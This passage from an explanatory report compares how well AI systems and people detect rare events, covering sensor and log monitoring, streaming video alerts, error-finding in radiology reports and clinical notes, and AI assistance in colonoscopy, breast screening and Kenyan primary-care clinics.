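The value of ε must also be the largest error at any level of probability, not the average. Wang measured the average errors of four methods on sensor data from simulated jet engines, and the lowest was 0.061. The largest error is at least as large as the average, so even the best of these methods would offer no guarantee for events that occupy less than about 6% of the time.

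A detector's performance depends heavily on what it measures and how well engineers have tuned it. On the engine data, one basic trigger called the model at 20% of time steps and still missed about 80% of critical events, roughly as many as random calls would miss. A trigger that adjusted its threshold to recent conditions called the model at 8.9% of time steps and missed 3.2% of critical events. Triggering on how far sensor readings had strayed from normal worked far better than triggering on the detector's own uncertainty.

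Even when the trigger works, the language model can get the answer wrong. In 20 of 1,600 diagnoses, the models rated a problem as low or medium in severity although the sensor readings were highly abnormal. The two hit rates multiply, so if the detector passes on 97% of critical events and the model recognises 95% of those, the system catches 92%. Wang recommends that software escalate any case where the model's rating conflicts with the readings.

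### Watching a continuous stream

A streaming model doesn't need a separate detector. Yao and colleagues built one that receives one video frame per second by default. Each second, it stays silent, speaks, or passes a difficult question to a larger model while it keeps watching. Its reaction time depends on how fast it computes rather than on a polling interval.

The system can still miss an event that falls between two frames, or a detail too subtle for its model, which must be small to answer within a second. The model has 8 billion parameters, few by current standards. Keeping every frame would fill its context window within a few hundred seconds, so the software keeps only the latest frames as images and condenses older ones into text, which covers about two hours. The model can't recover visual details that the text leaves out. The system also uses computing power continuously, since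 it makes 86,400 decisions a day even if nothing happens.

In tests of everyday uses, human raters preferred this model to Doubao's video-call assistant in 77.6% of comparisons and to Gemini's in 87.9%. It won every comparison that involved monitoring and alerts. These results show that it suits monitoring better than assistants that wait for a question, but they do not measure how often it catches the events it watches for.

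*StreamArena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured hits directly and included people. Its 243 videos average 88.8 minutes and cover films, tutorials, sport and other subjects. In 774 tasks, a user asks the system to watch for something and then says nothing more. The system must raise an alert with the right content between half a second before the event and two seconds after it.

| Correct alerts | All tasks | Wait of up to 30 s | 30 s to 4 min | Over 4 min |
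|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.5% | 94.6% | 91.3% | 83.4% |
| StreamMind | 11.6% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 7.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| AURA | 3.7% | 8.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ThinkStream | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

People did about eight times as well as the best system, StreamMind, which Zhang and colleagues built themselves. This is the clearest evidence so far of a human advantage in watching, though the test may overstate how large the gap would be in a control room. The test counts an alert five seconds late as a failure, but a plant operator would usually still find it useful. StreamMind checks the video every two seconds, so only one or two checks fall within the permitted window.

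The other three systems use small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Leading commercial models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested only on answering questions, because they do not speak unprompted. Software that called one of these models every second might do much better, at a much higher price.

The test also provides little evidence about long watches. The videos are long, but only 93 of the 774 tasks required more than four minutes of waiting. People did worse on those, which is consistent with a vigilance decrement, but the events may also have been harder to spot. Every task contains an event, so the scores do not show how often a system would raise false alarms during a watch when nothing happens. Zhang and colleagues ran each system only once.

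### Why silence is hard to learn

A streaming model has to learn when to stay silent, but ordinary training pushes it towards never speaking at all. If one alert is due in an hour of video, silence is correct for 3,599 of the 3,600 seconds, so a model that never spoke would be right 99.97% of the time.

Yao and colleagues counter this by giving some answers more weight in training. The start of a spoken response has a weight of 1.5, the first second of a silence 1, and each further second of silence 0.4. This is a modest correction, because the silent seconds in the example above would together still have about 960 times the weight of the alert. The researchers also build many training examples around the moments when something happens, so events are far more common in training than on a real watch.

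The weights lower the model's threshold for speaking but don't make it better at recognising events. In theory, a model trained with them multiplies the odds that it should speak by 1.5/0.4, or 3.75, so it favours speaking once the true probability that an alert is due passes 21%, instead of 50%. Whether the extra hits are worth the extra false alarms depends on how rare the events are where the system is used.

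The timing of each example must also be right. If a flame is already visible three seconds before the labelled moment, the model learns to ignore flames for three seconds. Yao and colleagues therefore have software check every frame between the user's request and the labelled moment, and they discard the example if the target appears earlier.

### Reading machine logs

Computer systems write a line to a log whenever something happens, such as a user signing in or a disk failing. *CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that produces 200 million lines an hour. That is about 56,000 lines a second, so no team of people could read them. At ten tokens a line, the log would fill a million-token context window in less than two seconds.

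*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and logs, points out that the most informative events are often rare or buried in routine messages, and that a failure may develop through a long chain of events across several services. A model that reads the logs one small piece at a time may find nothing wrong in any of the pieces. False alarms are also a problem because real faults are so rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one line in 100,000, engineers would receive 2,000 false alerts an hour.

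Having a model read everything would take 2 billion tokens an hour. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $60,000 an hour with GPT-4, or $30 per million tokens. Small models are now far cheaper. In SentinelBench, tasks with Qwen 3.5 9B typically cost one or two cents at May 2026 prices, and the agents used at least 70,000 tokens per task, which implies a price of at most about 30 cents per million.

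| Price per million tokens | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (the GPT-4 estimate) | $60,000 | $526 million |
| $1 | $2,000 | $17.5 million |
| $0.30 (upper estimate for Qwen 3.5 9B) | $600 | $5.3 million |

A large company could afford the last of these, for Qwen, but Qwen completed only 39% to 50% of SentinelBench's watch-only tasks. The cost figures leave out the model's replies and any reasoning before them.

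Most companies use simpler tools. In a survey that Huang and colleagues cite, 75.5% of the tools that engineers used to find faults in logs relied on hand-written rules, such as one that raises an alert whenever "OutOfMemory" appears. CodeAD uses a language model to write such rules. It gives the model similar stretches of log, some normal and some faulty, and prompts it to write a short program that distinguishes them. CodeAD tests each program on more examples and returns any that fail to the model for correction. The finished rules run on ordinary computers without the model.

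This cost less than $4 for each of three public collections of logs. CodeAD also scored an average of 3.6 points higher than the best earlier method on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of faults found with the share of alerts that are correct.

Rules written from past faults may not match a new one. To keep false alarms down, CodeAD treats any stretch of log that matches no rule as normal, so a new fault could pass without an alert. A company could instead send only the unmatched stretches to a language model. If they made up 1% of the log, the model would process 20 million tokens an hour, which would cost $20 an hour at $1 per million tokens.

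## Who catches more errors in medical records, language models or clinicians?

Medicine has the most direct comparisons, because researchers can give people and models the same records and count the errors each finds. These tests measure proofreading rather than keeping watch. On radiology reports, good models find about as many errors as radiologists, and in one recent study they found many more. On clinical notes, the best published score for a model falls between the scores of two doctors.

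### Radiology reports

Other doctors act on the reports that radiologists write or dictate after examining scans. Speech-recognition software may mishear a word, or a tired radiologist may put "left" for "right". *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2024) compared how well OpenAI's GPT-4 and six radiologists found errors in 200 reports from one hospital. The researchers had inserted 150 errors into half of the reports: omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and a mixed "other" group. Gertz said that nobody had made this comparison before (Radiological Society of North America, *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, 2024).

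GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors. The two senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, while the two attending physicians (fully trained specialists) and the two residents (doctors in training) averaged 80.0%. One senior radiologist found 94.7%, clearly more than GPT-4. The gap between GPT-4 and the senior average was not statistically significant, but a test with 150 errors could easily miss a real difference of that size. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest person took 25.1.

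Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested eight models on errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had made in their ordinary work. They started with 4,480 reports that had modification records and dropped misdiagnoses, disputed cases and any report that required another look at the scan, which left 1,363. The models searched most of these reports. GPT-4 found 65% of the errors, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, found the most, 89%.

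The two best models and eight people then read 100 further reports containing 120 errors, mixed with 100 error-free ones.

| Errors found | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Junior radiologists | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions (32) | 78% | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| Additions (19) | 53% | 63% | 84% | 66% |
| Wrong meaning (27) | 93% | 74% | 83% | 74% |
| Wrong location (29) | 97% | 97% | 88% | 93% |
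| Other (13) | 92% | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| All (120) | 83% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Clinically significant only | 80% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Not clinically significant | 91% | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1's small overall lead came from catching errors that did not matter clinically. On clinically important errors, the models and the radiologists were within three percentage points of each other. Doctors from other specialties found only 66% of all errors and non-doctors found 38%, and both groups raised far more false alarms.

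The false-alarm rates also weaken DeepSeek-R1's lead. Its d′ is about 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the junior radiologists, which reverses the order of their hit rates. But the reversal depends on about two extra false alarms in 100 reports, so the safest conclusion is a draw. The answer key also favors DeepSeek-R1 somewhat, because the researchers used models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest errors that the first annotator might have missed. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the key could still lack errors that both the annotator and the models missed.

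In a much larger study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had two senior radiologists check 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming. They found errors in 4,431 (4.6%). A junior radiologist had drafted each report and a senior one had reviewed it as part of normal work. If the hospital supplied the final versions, as seems likely, two people had already missed these errors.

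Wang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 of the reports and chose Alibaba's Qwen3. On the full collection, it flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct. That implies about 500 false alarms in 91,151 error-free reports, or roughly one in 200. This is strong evidence that a model can proofread reports without giving users too many false alarms, even when errors are only as common as they are in practice. The result is also surprisingly good given that the two senior radiologists often disagreed at first. When one flagged a report, the other had flagged it only about 79% of the time.

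The same study's comparison with people is less convincing. Three other radiologists and Qwen3 read 300 reports containing 335 errors and had to assign each error to one of five categories. Qwen3 got 96% right. The radiologists, who had ten, six and three years of experience, got 67%, 53% and 45%. But readers got no credit for errors they noticed and put in the wrong category, so these figures understate how many errors people noticed. Every report contained an error, so the comparison could not measure false alarms on error-free reports. The errors ranged from a fracture recorded on the wrong side to a misnumbered line, and Wang and colleagues did not grade their severity.

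Models do worse when detecting an error requires medical reasoning. For *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) inserted a potentially harmful error into each of 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. The models did best on inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent scan for a patient with normal findings, and worst on impossible statements, such as a description of "metal calcifications" in the brain (calcifications consist of calcium). GPT-4.1 flagged only 46% of the impossible statements in CT reports and 34% in MRI reports.

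Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues say that trained radiologists would quickly spot such statements, but they did not test any radiologists. Some of the other errors in their study may have been undetectable. For example, if a report mentions a tumour's side only once, nobody can tell from the text that "left" should be "right". GPT-4.1 is newer than the GPT-4 that found 82.7% of the errors in 2024, so the choice of errors can affect a score more than a year of progress in models does.

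### Errors in clinical notes

Many errors in clinical notes are visible only to someone who knows medicine. The main test of the ability to catch such errors is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,848 short texts. Each text is either correct or contains one error in a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, the next step in care or the organism that caused an infection. Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, into which annotators inserted a right or wrong answer. The rest are real notes from Seattle-area hospitals, and medical students inserted the errors in those. In the test set, 51.3% of the texts contain an error.

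Two doctors read part of the test set. They judged 79.6% and 71.6% of the texts correctly, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged 70.2% correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 67.5%, although it caught far more of the errors than anyone else. Its false-alarm rate follows from the published figures, because

accuracy = (share with errors × hit rate) + (share without errors × (1 − false-alarm rate))

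For o1-preview, this is 0.675 = (0.513 × 0.952) + (0.487 × 0.382), so the model wrongly flagged about 62% of the correct texts. The doctors' rates below are approximate because calculating them requires assuming that the texts the doctors read had the same mix of errors as the whole test.

| | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
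| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 95% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 63% | 22% | 1.1 |

Of the four, o1-preview had the lowest accuracy, but it had a higher d′ than the second doctor. Its main weakness was a very low threshold for calling something an error. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, it would have judged about 75% of the texts correctly.

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, showed how much a model's instructions affect its ability to find errors. In their automated procedure, one model studies another's mistakes on practice texts, along with the right answers, and rewrites the other model's instructions. The best instructions for GPT-5 told it to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice. They also included some medical facts, such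 as the usual cause of a certain heart infection.

| Accuracy on MEDEC | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original instructions | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5, original instructions | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, tuned instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

With the tuned instructions, GPT-5 scored between the two doctors overall but below both on the hospital notes, which are probably the better guide to daily work. The exam questions behind the other texts are public, so models may have seen them in training. The tuning also used 2,189 practice texts with answers, and Ben Abacha and colleagues describe no such preparation for the doctors. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

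MEDEC also includes 57 texts that recommend the wrong drug, the closest any of these tests comes to checking a prescription. The doctors caught 80% and 82% of the drug errors they saw, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 70% and o1-preview caught 96%. However, o1-preview also flagged most correct texts, so its 96% is weak evidence that it could distinguish wrong drugs from right ones. The doctors were also not pharmacists, who have to consider the dose, the patient's other medicines and how well their kidneys work when checking a real order.

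Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, devised a stricter test that a model cannot pass by flagging everything. It uses pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, which is correct in one note and wrong in the other. The model reads each note separately and passes a pair only if it flags the note with the error and clears the other. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the pairs.

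Of 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 13 did worse than that, and the best, Qwen3-32B, succeeded with 28% of pairs. A hospital could run these open models on its own computers to keep patient data private. GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, scored 42.3% on the exam-based MEDEC texts, the only set it was tested on. Zhang and Beheshti did not test people.

The models often located the error but did not recognize that the corrected sentence in the other note was fine. On the exam-based texts, when a model flagged both notes of a pair, it had cited the faulty sentence as its evidence in the note with the error 70% of the time on average. Many of these models would still have respectable F1 scores. If half of the notes contain an error, a model that flags every note catches all the errors and gets an F1 of 67 out of 100. The three models with the highest F1 on the exam-based texts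 were the three worst at telling paired notes apart.

Some models' threshold for flagging a note also varied with the language. Qwen3-8B flagged 36% of Chinese notes and 69% of Japanese ones, although the share that contained errors was only somewhat higher in the Japanese set (64% against 50%). A hospital would therefore have to test a model in the language of its own records.

### Long, fragmented records

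The texts in MEDEC are short, whereas a real patient's file may contain years of letters, test results and notes from several hospitals. Models answer simple questions about long files well. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on many medical tests, including LongHealth, which has models extract and sort information from long, invented patient files. The models averaged 83% and 80% on LongHealth's two tasks.

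Language models do much worse when they have to combine many documents into a full account. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports results on a test from the company Wisedocs that imitates the work of people who review medical records for insurance and healthcare claims. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Only the harder questions count towards the score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each.

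Different models fail for different reasons. GPT-6.2 Sol was the most accurate, with almost 99% of its answers free of contradictions with the record. But it was not among the top three overall, so at least 57% of its answers must have left out something important. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers most often (64.8%), but about 23% of all its answers were complete and also contradicted the record. Someone using GPT-6.2 Sol would mainly need to look for omissions, which are harder to notice than false statements.

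Artificial Analysis lists scores only for models, so its results don't show whether a doctor or claims reviewer would pass more than 43.9% of the time. The test also involves summarizing evidence rather than searching for errors. A model that omits a kidney test from its summary could still notice it when checking a dose, though the omission is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Which side the tests favour

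Errors are far more common in most of these tests than in daily work. Half of the reports in the Cologne and Wenzhou comparisons contained at least one error, compared with 4.6% of the reports in Kunming. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the tests probably overstate how many errors they would catch in daily work. A model that reads each report in a separate call cannot learn from earlier reports how rare errors are, so its hit rate should fall less. But the tests also make models that raise many false alarms look better than they would in daily work, because false alarms make up a smaller share of flags when errors are common. The table applies the measured rates to 10,000 documents, 460 of which contain one error each.

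| | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior radiologists (Wenzhou) | 368 | 95 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Wenzhou) | 382 | 286 | 57% |
| o1-preview (MEDEC) | 437 | 5,915 | 7% |

DeepSeek-R1 would catch 14 more errors than the junior radiologists but raise three times as many false alarms. Staff would probably stop reading o1-preview's alerts within days.

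Inserted errors are often easier to find than real ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested their two best models on 200 English reports with inserted errors. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, found 94% of these errors, compared with 83% of the real errors in the Chinese reports. About half of that gap arises because the English reports contained fewer omissions, which are hard to find; with the same mix of errors as the Chinese reports, DeepSeek-R1 would have found about 88%. The rest of the gap could be due to the language or to how obvious the inserted errors were.

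Models seem to benefit more than people when errors are obvious. Radiologists found 80% to 89% of the inserted errors in Cologne and 78% to 80% of the real ones in Wenzhou, while GPT-4 found 83% in Cologne and 65% in Wenzhou. This is only a hint, because the two studies differ in many other ways, including language. The Wenzhou sample, by contrast, is biased in favor of human readers. Its errors came from reports that had been modified, so a colleague had probably already noticed many of them. Errors that people habitually overlook would be scarce in such a sample.

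People also know when they are being tested. They expect errors and may read more carefully than they would at the end of an ordinary list of reports, so their scores are probably too high. Models are also told to look for errors, but a hospital would give them the same instruction with every report, so this part of the test matches real use.

Short sessions also favour people, though perhaps not by much during the day. The fastest reader in Cologne took 25.1 seconds per report, or less than an hour and a half for all 200. The radiologists in Kunming needed about five hours for their 300, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether their accuracy fell over that time. Breast screening specialists who chose their own pace and breaks showed little or no decline in performance over 200 cases. But Zhou and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which radiologists made more errors reading body scans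 on overnight shifts than during the day, and none of the comparisons here tested people at night.

The models' largest advantage may be that everyone in these tests works from text alone. A radiologist who doubts a sentence in a report would normally open the scan, and a doctor would look up the patient's history or ask a colleague. The radiologists in the Kunming comparison could do none of this. The Wenzhou test included no reports whose errors only the scan could reveal, and such errors are among the most dangerous. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the report may still be consistent and well written, and proofreading will not find the mistake.

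## Does AI help clinicians keep up their detection rates in live work?

Some AI systems search medical images for abnormalities instead of proofreading the reports on them. They are neural networks trained for this task, not language models. In trials on real patients, these systems have generally helped clinicians detect more in colonoscopy and breast screening. It is less certain whether they prevent detection rates from falling over the working day, which researchers have tested directly in colonoscopy. The main live evidence on a language model comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where it checked clinicians' decisions while patients were still there.

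### Searching for growths in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back out. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor sets the pace, as a mammogram reader does, but the picture keeps moving, so a growth may be visible only briefly.

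The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *The Relationship Between Colonoscopy Practice Style, Operator Ergonomics and Procedure Quality* gives the accepted minimum as 30% for men and 20% for women, among people aged 50 or over without symptoms. The detection rate is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. A lower rate in the afternoon could mean that doctors missed more adenomas or that fewer of the afternoon's patients had them.

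Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor then decides whether it is one. According to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, doctors miss growths for two main reasons: they fail to recognise one that is on the screen, or they hurry and never point the camera at it. CADe can help only with the first. To address the second, the researchers developed a system that monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the tube.

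### Detection early and late in the day

Lu and colleagues combined two randomised trials from a hospital in Wuhan, with 1,780 patients. They divided each half-day into an early and a late session. The adenoma detection rate fell from 13.7% in early sessions to 5.7% in late ones without AI, but was 23.0% early and 22.1% late with it. AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.6 in early sessions and by 3.8 in late ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

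The published hourly counts also allow a comparison of mornings and afternoons.

| End of procedure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 to 10:59 | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| 11:00 to 12:59 | 7.9% | 23.4% |
| 13:00 to 14:59 | 9.8% | 16.6% |
| 15:00 to 16:59 | 2.0% | 16.7% |

With AI, the detection rate hardly changed within each half-day, but it was lower in the afternoon (16.6% overall) than in the morning (24.2%). This drop of 7.6 percentage points is about as large as the drop without AI, from 12.1% to 5.0%. It doesn't appear in the comparison of early and late sessions because each of those groups includes both mornings and afternoons. Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, but not to a time of day, so afternoon patients may have had fewer adenomas. Whatever the cause of the drop, the data do not show that AI kept detection constant all day.

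The results also differed between the AI systems.

| | Early sessions | Late sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CADe only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Speed monitoring only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

Detection rates fell by more percentage points with CADe alone than without AI, although the fall with CADe alone was proportionally smaller and not statistically significant. Rates held steady only in the groups with speed monitoring. This suggests that doctors missed adenomas late in a session partly because they inspected the lining less thoroughly, which a box on the screen cannot correct. Haste is probably not the whole explanation, because unassisted doctors' detection rate fell from 17.5% to 7.1% even when they took at least six minutes to withdraw the scope.

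The unassisted doctors had a lot of room for improvement. They found adenomas in only 10% of patients overall, which is low even for a group whose average age was 49 and in which many had not come for screening. The late decline is also based on few cases, since unassisted doctors found adenomas in just 15 patients in late sessions.

Other studies of time of day are weaker or have conflicting results. Lei, Wang and colleagues, in *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day*, reviewed colonoscopies from a hospital in Sichuan and found that time of day had no effect on detection. But the doctors used CADe on all the patients, so the study does not show that the detection rate would have fallen without AI.

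*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) compares colonoscopies done with and without AI, 303 in total. The detection rate fell significantly over the day without AI but not with it. However, the overall rate was 39% with AI and 43% without, which was not a significant difference. If AI prevented a decline without raising the overall rate, the doctors working without it must have done at least as well as those using AI earlier in the day. A steadier rate is of little use to patients if doctors do not find more adenomas.

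Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern in Montreal. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, they analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in the doctor's daily schedule. Without CADe, the detection rate was 39.4% in the first three procedures and 40.9% in later ones. With CADe, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%, so the benefit disappeared. The researchers suggest alert fatigue, meaning that doctors responded less to alerts after seeing many of them. That is plausible, but they do not report how many alerts doctors ignored, and their data came from routine practice rather than a randomised trial.

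*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a 2025 trial, reported a result closer to the Wuhan one. CADe raised the detection rate by 11.0% in the morning and 15.6% in the afternoon. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a Latvian study with only two doctors, found slight increases in detection with AI in both mornings and afternoons, but neither was statistically significant.

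### Whether there is a decline to prevent

AI can offset a decline in detection rates only if one occurs. Alexander Lee and colleagues looked for such a decline at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, in *Endoscopist fatigue estimates and colonoscopic adenoma detection in a large community-based setting*. They had records of 259,064 procedures by 126 specialists, including 76,445 screening or follow-up colonoscopies. Adenoma detection was similar in mornings and afternoons and did not depend on how many procedures the doctor had already done that day, according to Becker's ASC's *Endoscopist fatigue doesn't affect adenoma detection rate*.

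This is many times more data than in all the studies of AI and time of day described above combined. However, *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day* (Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues, 2018) analysed an even larger set of 86,624 colonoscopies and did find a fall.

Shift patterns may explain part of the disagreement. A doctor who works the full day has been working for hours by mid-afternoon, but if a clinic divides the day between two doctors, comparing its mornings with its afternoons compares two fairly rested people. Lu and colleagues cite a study of doctors who worked the full day, in which the detection rate was 26.1% in the morning and 21.0% in the afternoon. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* cites research that found no such reduction when doctors worked in half-day blocks.

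Shift patterns cannot fully account for the Kaiser result, because Lee and colleagues also counted each doctor's earlier procedures. Workload may explain more of it. The specialists did a median of six procedures a day, and Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017) reports that the researchers limit their conclusion to "the range of procedure volumes evaluated". Detection rates could still decline in a clinic where doctors do more procedures a day.

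CADe can be worth using even where doctors do not tire. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. Using the three systems with the best evidence, doctors found adenomas in 15% to 26% more patients than without CADe, which would raise a 30% detection rate to between 34.5% and 38%.

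CADe does not always raise detection rates. A trial of 1,373 people, summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, found rates of 54.7% with CADe and 53.9% without, and concluded that CADe did not help where doctors already found many adenomas. But *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* also reports almost no difference where rates were lower, with 38.4% using CADe and 37.7% without it among 497 patients. The additional adenomas found with CADe also tend to be tiny. In the 2025 trial, doctors found 413 adenomas of up to 5 mm with CADe and 323 without it, but about the same number of larger ones.

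### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also advised the radiologists as they read.

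*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the first results, from 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports a later analysis, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 under standard reading, an increase of 29%. AI also reduced their reading workload by 44%.

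Finding more cancers at screening may not help patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A stronger test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These tend to be more aggressive, and a screening programme that catches dangerous tumours earlier should leave fewer of them.

In the latest MASAI results, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The reduction was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading, and it did. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while the hit rate was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, so AI did more than lower the radiologists' criterion.

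MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists working with AI can find more cancers with much less reading. It does not show that AI counteracts fatigue, because the published comparisons do not break results down by time on task, and specialists in England showed no measurable fall in cancers found over a session even without AI. The radiologists may have benefited from the software's advice, from knowing which mammograms were high-risk, or from having fewer to read, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

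Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, instead used AI as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and colleagues discussed any mammogram with a high enough AI score, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. This arrangement worked better than conventional double reading. It also prevents a tired radiologist from dismissing the software's alert alone, which a doctor can do during a colonoscopy.

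### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's heartbeat, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed the whoosh "on any other day" and credits AI Consult, a tool that checks her work.

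AI Consult is triggered whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which responds in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes every decision.

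*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits in 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the model ran without showing its alerts, so that researchers could tell which ones it would have raised. Doctors who did not know about the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The error rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

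| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every type, but about half of their treatment plans still contained an error. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. They saw only the notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where an alert may prompt a clinician to write down something they already knew. OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees took part in the analysis.

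A green tick did not reliably mean there was no error. The next table shows how often the raters found an error for each colour of the model's last response, including responses that clinicians never saw.

| Visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

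Red alerts went with many more errors in diagnosis and treatment than green alerts did, but the colours gave no information about errors in the choice of tests.

The tool worked much better after Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a colleague in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

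Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger red alerts in fewer visits, down from 45% to 35%. They may have learned from the alerts, although long reliance on AI can erode skill.

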